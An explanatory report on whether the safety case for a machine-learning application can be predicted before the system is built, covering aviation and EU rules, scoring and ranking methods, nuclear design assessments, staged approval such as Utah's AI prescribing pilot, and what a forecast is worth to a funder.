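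EASA has also been adding types of learning to its guidance one at a time. The 2024 guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It includes initial objectives for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

In November 2025, EASA followed its guidance with a formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the requirements of the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 with supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

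EASA (2026) then released a draft of the next guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

Symbolic AI came last in this sequence, although Ladkin considers most of it suitable for standard methods of checking software, so the sequence doesn't rank techniques from easy to hard to assure. Demand probably partly explains the order. Soudain reports that most of the applications EASA received used machine learning, although aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

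EASA suggests that other authorities could ask an applicant to describe a system's function, operating limits, human role, data, test evidence and monitoring before discussing how to approve it. They could also hold early, non-binding technical talks, which are much more extensive in nuclear licensing. This advice is useful for early forecasts because a team that can't answer these questions finds a problem before it formally applies.

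The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also recommends an incremental approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), starting with lower-risk uses and extending to more critical ones as experience grows. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and expects the two to need different assurance methods. A developer can classify a planned product as one or the other. The roadmap gives an order for introducing AI but no scale for comparing two particular applications.

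### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. *Self-Service or Not?* describes four risk levels:

| Risk level | Example |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring |
| High | Safety components in critical infrastructure |
| Limited | Chatbots |
| Low | Non-interactive classifiers in non-sensitive areas |

A developer can usually apply this scheme before building a system, because the class depends mainly on the intended use. However, *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) calls the rules far from straightforward to apply, and describes an online tool built to study how much expertise people need to classify a system.

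The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that only some of the AI in products already covered by EU safety law counts as high-risk. The classification depends on the AI's role in the product and on whether the law requires an outside body to assess the product. To classify the warehouse vehicle, a developer therefore has to know product law as well as the vehicle's design.

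A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the consultancy DPO Centre.

The Act's four levels rank applications by potential harm. A social-scoring system would be illegal even if its developer had excellent evidence that it works exactly as specified. In a high-risk product, replacing an opaque network with a small model that people can inspect might make the safety case far easier without changing the risk level. A developer can learn early from the Act which legal duties to expect, but not whether the evidence for meeting them can exist.

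## Can applications be put in order from most to least assurable?

Official schemes sort applications into a few categories, often by something other than assurability. A funder with 30 proposals, or a company choosing its first product, would rather have a ranking that starts with the application most likely to get a convincing safety case.

### Ordering without weights

Some applications can be ranked without arithmetic. One application ranks above another if it is at least as easy on every criterion and easier on at least one. This rule is called dominance, and people who use it only have to agree which end of each scale is the hard one.

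Dominance completely orders the four versions of SCANNER, the solar-farm robot. From each version to the next, at least two of the scores on INSYTE's eight dimensions rise and none falls.

Dominance cannot rank any two of the three driving functions. Emergency braking scores lower than highway overtaking on design, functions and surroundings, but higher on both kinds of independence from people. The scores for the other two pairs are also mixed. Most engineers would still call emergency braking the easiest of the three to assure.

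The more criteria a list has, the more often this happens. Suppose two applications get random, unrelated scores from 0 to 5. On one criterion, the first is no harder than the second with probability 7/12. On eight criteria, the chance that either application dominates the other is:

2 × (7/12)⁸ ≈ 2.7%

If scores on different criteria were independent, dominance would order 62.5% of pairs of applications with two criteria. Adding the safety target, which INSYTE lacks, as a ninth criterion would lower the share to 1.6%. Real scores tend to be correlated, so dominance usually orders more pairs than this, but a more complete list of criteria still leaves more pairs unordered.

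Ranking by dominance can also put applications in the wrong order. Underspecification, for example, can make a safety case harder or easier, so neither more nor less of it is always worse. An application may also be better than another on every listed criterion but much worse on one that nobody listed.

### Adding up the scores

To order the remaining pairs, somebody has to decide how much each difficulty counts relative to the others. For example, applications could be scored on the difficulty of their environment and the scarcity of their data. A pavement delivery robot (X) might score 4 and 1, and a model that reads scans for an uncommon disease (Y) might score 2 and 2. Neither dominates the other, because X has the more difficult environment but Y has scarcer data.

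| Rule | X = (4, 1) | Y = (2, 2) | Harder to assure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 5 | 4 | X |
| Triple the second score, then add | 7 | 8 | Y |
| Multiply the scores | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Take the higher score | 4 | 2 | X |

If the scores are added, X is harder than Y when the second criterion's weight is below 2 and easier when it is above 2. The order therefore depends on the chosen weight. Porter and colleagues don't prioritize any of INSYTE's dimensions, though they allow users to do so, so INSYTE alone doesn't produce a ranking.

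Agreeing on weights wouldn't settle the order, because the scores are ordinal. They show that level 4 is harder than level 2 but not how much harder. The levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be relabelled 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 without changing their order. X would then be (6, 1) and Y would be (4, 4). With equal weights, Y would be harder by 8 to 7, although no one had changed a judgement. Dominance depends only on the order of the levels, so relabelling never changes its result.

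Multiplying the scores has another flaw if the scale starts at 0, because an application that scores 0 on one criterion and 5 on the other seven gets a total difficulty of 0.

The most serious doubts are also the hardest to put on any scale. At the highest of Dow's four levels of uncertainty, people don't know the structure behind the outcomes. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, people at that level can give at most a subjective ranking of what they know.

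Carmakers nevertheless routinely use a sum of ordinal scores. ISO 26262 sets the integrity level of a function from three ratings: severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). The standard gives the levels in a table, which *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces. Adding the three ratings gives the same level as the table in all 36 cells. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough.

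This rule gives the same level to two situations that drivers can hardly control: one that could kill but arises only a few times a year, and one that causes light injuries and arises on almost every drive. The tradeoff is a convention that a committee agreed on, though it may be a sensible one. INSYTE's dimensions have no agreed tradeoffs of this kind.

### What happened with risk matrices

Risk managers have used ordinal scores for decades, usually in a risk matrix, which combines a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g., less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

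A matrix can also reverse the order. Suppose it rates probabilities up to one third as low and up to two thirds as medium, and divides a 100-point loss scale the same way. Hazard A has a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 35, so its expected loss is about 12. Hazard B has a probability of 0.32 and a loss of 65, so its expected loss is about 21. Both losses are rated medium, but A's probability is rated medium and B's low, so the matrix can't place B above A, although B is the greater risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with fuel leaks.

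Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be rarer. An assurability ranking could easily have the same problem, because developers compensate for a hard task with low speed, close supervision or a small operating domain. The driving functions follow this pattern, since they have less independence when the task is harder.

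An assurability ranking is harder to check than a risk matrix. Anyone who knows the probability and the loss can multiply them and find out that the matrix was wrong. Assurability has no agreed quantity to check a ranking against, so a bad ranking could stay in use for years without anybody noticing.

People also don't use the scale evenly. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post summarising Douglas Hubbard's work, reports that 75% of answers on five-point scales are 3 or 4. If those two answers are equally common and the rest are spread evenly, two unrelated applications get the same score on a criterion about 30% of the time, compared with 20% if all five levels were equally common.

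### Putting a number on confidence

Another approach is to draft the safety argument for each application, calculate how much confidence it deserves and rank the applications by the result. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for calculating this confidence. For nine, they constructed a case in which the technique gives an implausible answer. They couldn't fairly test the other three, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

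In one of Graydon and Holloway's cases, a system has 21 hazards, all covered by good evidence. The technique rates the support for the safety claim at 0.80. They then replace the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggests the hazard is still there. The rating falls only to 0.77, and the technique still accepts the argument, because the 20 good items mask the bad one.

They then merge 19 of the well-covered hazards into a single hazard with the same kind of evidence. The system behaves as before, but the rating drops to 0.08 and the technique rejects the argument. This is particularly bad for ranking, because two applications could end up in either order depending on how finely their engineers divided the hazards.

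With another technique, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list was complete would hardly be 86% sure that the system was safe.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) replies with a method that checks the logic first. Assessors look for objections and decide whether each step of the argument is sound, and they calculate confidence only if every step passes. An argument with one discredited hazard would fail before anyone computed a number, so the number could not mask the problem.

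Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on regrouping is weaker. If two claims have confidence levels of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the first claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally, and a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of a test campaign, but the warehouse team could just as naturally list "hits a person" as one hazard or list standing, crouching and lying people separately.

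They say their numbers are subjective judgements that can help to compare one argument with another. Comparing two arguments for the same system seems reasonable, since the same assessors can judge both in the same way. A comparison between a truck and a scan reader is much harder to defend if different people assessed each one.

A more promising idea is to convert confidence into a failure probability. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who believes that a system's failure probability is below y but has a doubt x about this. In the worst case, the system fails on every demand if the belief is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is at most:

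x + y − xy

For a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands held with 99% confidence, the bound is about one in 100. For a claim of one in 1,000 held with 99.9% confidence, it is about one in 500, so the more modest claim gives the better guarantee. The bound has the same unit for every application, and anyone can compare it with the safety target. But it is extremely cautious, and somebody still has to choose between 99% and 99.9%.

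### How far do experts agree?

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked twelve experts from several European countries to judge the same safety function, taken from a public case study in a European nuclear research project. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation, requested more information, saw the information the others had received, and then discussed their judgements. Three of them doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it belonged in safety integrity level 2 or better, which means at most one failure in 100 demands.

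A quarter of the panel thus disagreed fundamentally with the rest, even though the field was established and the panel had held a structured discussion. The experts assessed only one system, so the experiment can't show whether they would have ranked several systems in the same order. A strict assessor and a lenient one can disagree about every system's level and still agree on which system is easier to assure.

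One person's ratings can also vary when repeated. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step again with the same premises, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a level. If engineers are similar, a difference of one level on one criterion is too small to order two applications, and some of the pairs that dominance seems to order are really ties.

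Khastgir and colleagues gave international experts written rules for rating severity and controllability, which reduced the variation in their ratings. They warn that the rules have to be exhaustive or very well explained, because any room for interpretation brings the variation back. They also point out that carmakers are biased towards low ratings because a lower integrity level makes development cheaper. Developers who rated the assurability of their own products would have a similar reason to call them easy to assure.

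Discussion also makes ratings more reliable, at least in the related field of software engineering research. Kitchenham, Sjoberg and colleagues (2010) had eight reviewers rate four software engineering papers with a nine-question checklist. The individual ratings agreed poorly, but four reviewers who discussed the papers in pairs were more reliable than eight who did not discuss them.

But people can agree on a ranking and still be wrong. Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts estimate safety risk no more accurately than other people, and that the usual ways of combining their estimates do not make them more valid. A panel might therefore produce a stable ranking of applications that does little to predict which safety cases succeed.

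### What does 95% refer to?

Measurements of the system itself avoid some of this subjectivity. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculate what they call an assurance measure for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. The measure is the probability that the true distance from the centreline is below two metres:

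Pr( |distance from centreline| < 2 m )

The true distance is uncertain during taxiing, so Asaadi and colleagues calculate its probability from a model of the whole system. The model combines the current image, the network's earlier estimates, the previous position and the output of a monitor for unfamiliar images. They fitted it to about 37,000 images from a flight simulator. In one test run, the calculated probability was about 95%.

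They also had to decide how much confidence is enough. By their rule, the claim no longer holds if the model gives at least a 30% probability that the aircraft is more than two metres off. They chose this threshold using their industrial partners' engineering judgement, to avoid both leaving the runway and stopping too often.

Suppose a second team calculates a 97% probability that a model reads a given scan correctly. That wouldn't make the scan reader two points more assurable than the aircraft, because the aircraft's figure depends on the two-metre limit and would fall with a tighter one. It comes from a simulator, applies to one moment of taxiing, and doesn't cover obstacles on the runway. The errors may also differ in severity, since being 2.1 metres off may be harmless on a wide runway and a missed tumour may be fatal.

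The figures can be compared when everything else is the same, such as for two networks on the same aircraft with the same limit and test conditions. Even then, the quality of the model matters. The model recognised every violation of the limit in three unseen test conditions for one version of the aircraft's network, but only 80% of violations for another version, tested on a clear late morning.

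To compare applications in general, both teams would have to express their results as a rate of dangerous failures and divide it by the allowed rate. They would also need finished systems. Asaadi and colleagues designed their measure for deciding when an aircraft should slow down or stop, and nobody can calculate it for a product that is only a proposal.

### The order doesn't stay the same

Even a perfect measure of assurability would not give one permanent ranking, because the order can change with the safety target. For example, a scan reader may already have 5,000 labelled scans in the archive, while a vehicle in a small hall meets ten people a day. But specialists disagree about some of the scan labels, so even a perfect model would appear to be wrong on about 2.5% of the scans.

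| Target | Vehicle | Scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 | 60 failure-free encounters, or six days | The archive is enough |
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 failure-free encounters, or 300 days | Impossible with these labels |

The scan reader is easier to assure than the vehicle at the lenient target but harder at the strict one, so a ranking that doesn't specify the target can't be correct at both.

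The design, the date and the developer's data can also change the order. Lane keeping falls far down the list if nobody is watching the road. An application that needs a better network may later move above one that needs specialists to agree on labels. Two companies with different data could correctly rank the same two applications in opposite orders.

One missing piece of evidence can also outweigh all the rest. Suppose two safety cases each need ten claims, and a forecaster estimates the chance that the team will be able to support each claim. In the first case, nine claims have a 99% chance and one has 10%. In the second, all ten have 85%. The first has the higher average, 90% against 85%. But a safety case needs all its claims, so if the chances are independent, the first succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.10, or about 9%, and the second with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

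Multiplying is better than averaging because it reflects how a safety case fails. But a team that divides its argument into more claims gets a lower result unless it raises the chance of each one. Multiplying also treats the claims as independent, although one good dataset might support five of them.

### Tiers and minimum conditions

A modest alternative is to sort applications into a few broad tiers, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 does with its technology classes. An error of one level on one criterion then usually doesn't change an application's tier, though it still can if the application is near a boundary. The disadvantage is that very different applications share a tier.

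Bloomfield and colleagues report that when the evidence points to integrity level 2 but leaves considerable doubt, safety assessors tend to treat the system as level 1. The mathematics supports this practice. Suppose the most likely failure probability is 0.003, in the middle of level 2, and the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, which has a long tail towards higher failure rates. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system is at level 2 or better, the average failure probability is in the range of level 1. For applications near a boundary between tiers, a forecaster could likewise choose the tier below the best guess unless there is a good reason for confidence.

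Pass-or-fail conditions prevent a single missing item from being hidden in an average. For example, a team might have to show that someone can define safe behaviour, that the team can run the required number of tests, and that the system can reach a safe state in time. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that soundness comes before numbers follows the same principle.

Each condition has to be necessary, or it will exclude applications that could succeed. If each of five conditions wrongly rejects 5% of the good applications, and the errors are independent, together they reject 23%. When an application fails a condition, assessors should also ask whether a design change, such as a slower vehicle or a different sensor, could let it pass. The conditions don't rank the applications that pass all of them.

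Some applications can be ranked by comparing them within a single domain. Two inspection robots for the same solar farm share a target, an environment and probably a reviewer, so most of the disputed weights don't affect which robot ranks higher. This is often enough for a developer, who is usually choosing between versions of one product, but it doesn't help a funder choosing between a truck and a scan reader.

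### Forecasts that somebody scores

Probabilities allow comparison across domains if they refer to a definite event, such as a named reviewer accepting the safety case by a deadline. A self-driving truck with a 70% chance then ranks above a scan-reading system with a 40% chance, without anyone having to decide how many points of environmental difficulty equal one point of missing data.

Outcomes can also show whether the forecaster is any good. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

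(f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose that 12 of 20 applications succeed. A forecaster who gives each of them a 60% chance scores 0.24. A second forecaster gives ten applications a 90% chance, of which nine succeed, and the other ten a 30% chance, of which three succeed. The second forecaster scores 0.15, and does better entirely because they distinguished the applications that were more likely to succeed from those that were less likely to.

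The main difficulty is that a safety case can take years, and it takes many results before anyone can trust small differences between forecasts. Confirming that applications with an 80% forecast succeed more often than those with a 70% forecast would take roughly 300 applications in each group. For the foreseeable future, scored forecasts could at best separate good prospects from poor ones, much as tiers do. Forecasters could learn faster from questions that resolve within months, such as whether a team will collect its 300 examples of people on the floor by June or whether the reviewer will accept its list of hazards.

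Such a forecast also depends on factors other than assurability. A rich company with an application that is hard to assure may have a better chance than a start-up with an easy one, because the start-up may run out of money first. Forecasters can reduce this problem by assuming a fixed budget and a developer who doesn't give up, but if the developer does give up, the forecast can't be scored.

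## How do other industries judge a safety case before construction?

A nuclear plant or a warship costs too much for its developer to find out at the end that nobody accepts the safety case. Some industries therefore ask for the argument early and review it again as the design develops. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes three versions, which a British defence standard set out for software:

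| Version | When the developer submits it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After reviewing the system's requirements | The main hazards, the safety targets, the planned argument and the kinds of evidence expected |
| Interim | After the initial design and first validation | The argument, updated to fit the detailed design |
| Operational | Just before the system enters service | Complete evidence that the system meets its requirements |

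In a preliminary safety case, the developer promises to produce nearly all of the evidence later, because there is no detailed design to analyse or test yet. The case still has to name the hazards, estimate their severity and likelihood, set tolerable failure rates and explain how the project will deal with each risk. The customer or regulator can then object to the plan before the developer has spent much on the project.

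Kelly retells how designers at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, left the safety case until they had a firm proposal for a plant. The safety department then found hazards that made a convincing case impossible. The first redesign was expensive and had other serious problems. Only the third redesign was acceptable, and for that one the designers had made the safety case part of the design requirements. Nobody knows how common this is, because few companies publicise such failures.

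A safety case written late also tends to be weaker, because its writers have to defend the design they are given. They may rely on estimated probabilities where an earlier design change would have given them a stronger argument.

### A plan for an engine controller

A preliminary argument can be quite specific. Kelly, Bate and colleagues wrote one in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case* for an aircraft engine controller that would replace a central computer with several processors on a shared data link. The design was new, so they expected certifiers to examine it closely.

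They started from a limit of about one aircraft lost to engine failure in 100,000 flight hours and allowed the controller a tenth of that, or one failure in a million hours. They then planned the evidence for each claim. For example, they would support the claim that the timing requirements were correct with simulations, engine trials and the record of similar engines that had run safely on such requirements for more than ten million hours. They would show that the controller met those requirements by analysing its schedule mathematically. They couldn't predict how much computing capacity it would need, so they chose a design to which engineers could easily add processors.

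Kelly and colleagues say that writing the plan increased their confidence in the final case. For the timing requirements, they could also draw on long experience with similar engines. A team that wants to use a neural network for a new task usually has no such experience.

### Assessing a reactor on paper

In Britain, a reactor developer can ask regulators to assess a design before anyone has applied to build it on a particular site. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides this Generic Design Assessment into three steps:

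| Step | Indicative time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Both sides agree on the scope, and the developer lists the gaps it already knows about |
| 2 | 12 months | ONR looks for "showstoppers" that could rule out the design |
| 3 | 24 months | ONR examines samples of the detailed evidence, typically across 22 technical topics |

The documents become more detailed as the process continues. Under an earlier four-step version of the process, the developers of one reactor first submitted a preliminary safety report and then successive versions of a pre-construction safety report, according to UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*.

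ONR accepts that much of the evidence can't exist until manufacturers have finished and tested the equipment. The developer may leave a question for later if the general case is already sufficient and the answer depends on, for example, the site or the operator's choices. If a problem is significant but solvable, ONR can give interim acceptance, but the developer needs a credible plan and the problem must be solved before safety-related construction starts. Full acceptance lasts ten years and doesn't guarantee a site licence.

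ONR won't assess a safety system, such as the control technology, on its own because it can't reach a balanced judgement without considering the rest of the plant. It would presumably also decline to assess a neural network submitted without the machine around it.

Four designs entered the first round in 2007. Developers withdrew two of them partway through. ONR doesn't give the reasons, so the withdrawals may have had nothing to do with safety. Of the other two, one finished in 2012 and the other finished in 2017 after a pause of several years. The assessment of a fifth design ran from 2013 to 2017. ONR expected the assessment of Rolls-Royce's small reactor to take 57 months, nine more than the indicative total, and to end in December 2026. In September 2026 the government told regulators to start assessing another reactor, the Xe-100 (World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design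 assessment* (2026)).

The assessments also changed designs. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, 2017), written by ONR staff, describes changes such as a hard-wired backup for a computer-based protection system. It also reports that developers' lists of possible faults were often incomplete and tended to leave out faults during shutdown, in fuel handling and in shared support systems such as cooling. ONR later noticed a similar gap in Rolls-Royce's submissions, which contained mainly analysis of the reactor at power and less on faults along the route fuel takes through the plant.

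These are gaps in the specification of a technology more than sixty years old, and reviewers found them on paper. A machine-learning team could benefit from the same kind of review, because a reviewer doesn't need a trained network to notice that a list of situations leaves out people lying on the floor.

### What carries over to machine learning

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from drawings because they know the physics and have records for many of the components, but they can't work out from a neural network's architecture and data-collection plan whether it will recognise a crouching person.

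ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the consultancy Adelard, concludes that the regulator's general safety principles still apply to machine learning but need more guidance. One reason is that a network's output can change abruptly between two tested inputs, so good results on both don't show how it will behave between them. Retraining is also a problem because the team must then repeat most of the tests.

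The evidence that a reactor developer postpones is therefore mostly confirmation, for instance that a pump performs as calculated, while a machine-learning developer has to postpone the main result. ONR's rules for reactors would require a gap that large to be closed before construction, but a machine-learning team can only close it by building the model.

Early approval of a machine-learning system can therefore only be conditional. A reviewer might agree that the argument will be good enough if the network finds 99% of people in an agreed test set and a separate scanner stops the vehicle in time. This agreement is valuable because the developer then knows what the reviewer will accept, but it provides little evidence about whether the network will reach 99%.

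Some requirements don't depend on the trained model at all. Like Adler and Klaes, the 2021 study expects developers to explain why something simpler than machine learning wouldn't do. It also describes three levels at which the people responsible might have to understand a model:

1. They know how reliable it is and how it is used.
2. They know what its training data covers and, broadly, why it makes its decisions.
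3. They can trace individual decisions in detail.

According to the study, in 2021 the first two were feasible and the third was out of reach for most commercial products. Before paying for data, the team should find out whether a reviewer will insist on the third.

Regulators have started to practise such reviews. In a seven-month project, ONR (2026) and its partners examined two applications that use supervised learning to interpret images. According to the ONR funding proposal, the project was to outline mock safety cases, focusing on claims and arguments. An international group wrote a mock case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). Such exercises can show whether reviewers would accept an argument's structure, but not whether a real project could supply the evidence.

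### A preliminary safety case for the warehouse vehicle

For the warehouse vehicle, with a target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 encounters, the core of a preliminary safety case might look like this:

| Planned claim | Evidence still needed | First result | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing simpler would do | A trial with a laser scanner that stops for any object | Month 1 | The scanner is safe and fast enough by itself |
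| The requirements are complete | A hazard review with warehouse staff and the assessor | Month 1 | They can't agree on which misses are dangerous |
| The network detects people on the floor | 300 staged examples, and a reason to believe that volunteers lie the way injured people do | Month 3 | A pilot network misses more than 30 of the 300 |
| The vehicle stops if the network fails | Tests of the monitor and brakes | Month 3 | It can't stop before reaching the person |
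| The whole vehicle meets the target | 30,000 failure-free encounters with an unchanged model | Month 12 | The model needs updating more than once every five months |

The third claim is probably the weakest, because more examples won't provide the argument about volunteers. The last claim takes a lot of resources to support, but the work is straightforward.

Testing a doubtful claim early lowers the average cost of testing if the test is cheap. Suppose the test with people on the floor costs 1 unit and has a 40% chance of ending the project, while the five-month trial costs 5 units and has a 10% chance. If the team runs the test with people on the floor first, it needs the trial only 60% of the time, so the average cost is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 units. In the opposite order, the average is 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 units.

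The team should write the last column before it has any results, because people who have just spent three months on a network will find reasons to accept 35 misses. *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case* (Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert, 2024) recommends building a safety case step by step, especially with eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and try to eliminate them. This makes it harder to look only for supporting evidence.

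### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators can also approve a system in stages and let it gather evidence in use. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

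- **Patients 1 to 100:** a physician approves every prescription.
- **Patients 101 to 500:** a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- **After patient 500:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

By the 3/p rule, 100 patients without a serious error would support a bound of 3%, and 500 would support 0.6%. Testing on that many patients is enough to expose a common error but not a rare one. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance that it will make none among the first 500. The short list of treatments probably improves safety more than the patient counts do, because it limits how much harm any one mistake can do.

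Utah hasn't declared the system safe. Its agreement with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch, relaxes certain rules, and states that this is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

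Nuclear operators work in stages too. Kelly reports that the Sizewell B power station needed separate safety cases before loading fuel, first generating power and supplying the grid. But the plant already existed by the first of those stages. Utah's approach is much cheaper, and it suits applications in which the first few hundred uses can do little harm and a person has time to check each one, as a physician can check a prescription before the patient gets it. It doesn't suit a car's braking system, because nobody can approve every braking decision.

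A team that copies the scheme should also set an error limit for each stage, because reaching the 100th patient shows only that 100 people have used the system.

### What is a forecast worth?

Suppose a machine-learning system costs 10 to build, in millions of dollars for example. If it gets a convincing safety case, it is worth 30, and otherwise nothing. With a 25% chance of success, building it outright loses money on average:

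0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5

Now suppose a study costs 1 and predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, both for systems that would succeed and for systems that would fail. Out of 100 such proposals, the results would be:

| Forecast | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 20 | 15 |
| Unfavourable | 5 | 60 |

A funder who builds only the 35 with a favourable forecast pays 100 for the studies and 350 for construction, and gets systems worth 600. That is a gain of 150, or 1.5 per proposal:

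0.20 × 30 − 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 1.5

The study doesn't have to be very accurate to break even. With these figures, it needs to be right 68% of the time in both groups. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because a study that always predicted failure would be right 75% of the time, but the funder would build nothing and waste the money spent on studies.

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the chance of success were 80% before the study, it would still be 50% after an unfavourable forecast, and building would gain 5 on average. The developer should therefore build whatever the study finds, and so should not pay 1 for it.

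Stopping conditions can be worth as much as a forecast. Suppose a team does no study but learns for certain, after spending 4 of the 10, whether the safety case will succeed, and stops if it won't. The average result is then 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 4 = 2. Adding the study raises it to 2.4. Real projects seldom get such a clear answer so early, but the example shows why teams should schedule the most informative tests first in a preliminary safety case.

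### Funding, licensing and refusal

Funding decisions are the easiest use of these forecasts to defend, because a wrong forecast would cost money or delay a good project but wouldn't put anyone at risk. Britain's Ministry of Defence already wants the safety part of its main investment decision to rest on a safety case report that sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the recommended option. A funder of machine learning could do the same and pay in instalments, each tied to a result in the preliminary safety case.

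A licensing authority could use forecasts to decide how to allocate its experts' time, and offer early reviews like ONR's. The 2021 study for ONR suggests grading the "assurance challenge" of an application from 1 to 4 by its autonomy and importance to safety, and starting with the lower grades. In an updated route map, ONR (2026) still compares the risk of deployment with autonomy and the consequences of failure. But because models change so fast, an early acceptance should expire in much less than ten years.

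Refusing permission because of a forecast is much harder to justify. In the example, 5 of the 65 proposals with an unfavourable forecast would have succeeded, a fifth of all those that would have. The developer usually bears the cost of trying, and the public is at risk only once the system is in use, by which time the regulator can examine the actual safety case. A forecast seems enough reason to refuse only if the trial itself would endanger people.

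Officials may still be tempted to refuse too often. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) attributes part of the British nuclear sector's costs and delays to a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. An official who approves a harmful system may lose their job, but hardly anyone will hear about a useful one that was never built. Refusing a useful screening device, for example, leaves some patients with undetected disease.

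Developers will also learn what the forecasters want to see. Under the 2021 grading, a fully automatic system of medium importance gets a 4, but one that only advises an operator gets a 2. A developer could call the system an adviser even if the operator will have no time to question its advice. If such tactics raise the share of bad proposals that get a favourable forecast from 20% to 50%, the average gain of 1.5 becomes a loss of 0.75, and the funder would do better to do nothing. One defence is to tie any approval to the developer's description, so that removing the operator later requires a new review.

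Even an honest favourable forecast can do harm if people treat it as a promise. In the example, 15 of the 35 favoured proposals (43%) fail. By the time a team learns that its project will probably fail, stopping may no longer make financial sense. If the team has spent 8 of the 10 and the chance of success has dropped to 10%, finishing costs another 2 for an expected return of 3. A new project with the same odds would not be worth starting, because it would cost the full 10 for that return. But finishing this one is rational, and everyone involved will then want the reviewer to approve it.

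Assessors can also become invested in a design. ONR wants a design to be reasonably mature before it starts an assessment, partly to stay out of the developer's design process. An assessor who has spent two years suggesting improvements may find it hard to reject the result. It would be safer to have someone else judge the final safety case, and to give that person the stopping conditions the team wrote at the beginning.

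## Do the criteria work for general-purpose AI models?

A warehouse team can write a preliminary safety case because it knows what the vehicle is for and where it will drive. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, doesn't know what the model will be used for or where. One customer may use it to write software, another to answer patients' questions, and another to run an online shop.

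Most of the usual criteria then cannot be applied. The assumptions in the safety contract would have to allow almost any text, and nobody could write a guarantee that covers all of it. In Burton and Herd's sorting, the task, the environment and the model would all be highly uncertain, so a convincing case would be inconceivable with the methods of 2023. Companies release these models anyway, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading developers. This is possible because the developers' safety cases make a different claim.

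### Safety cases organised by harm

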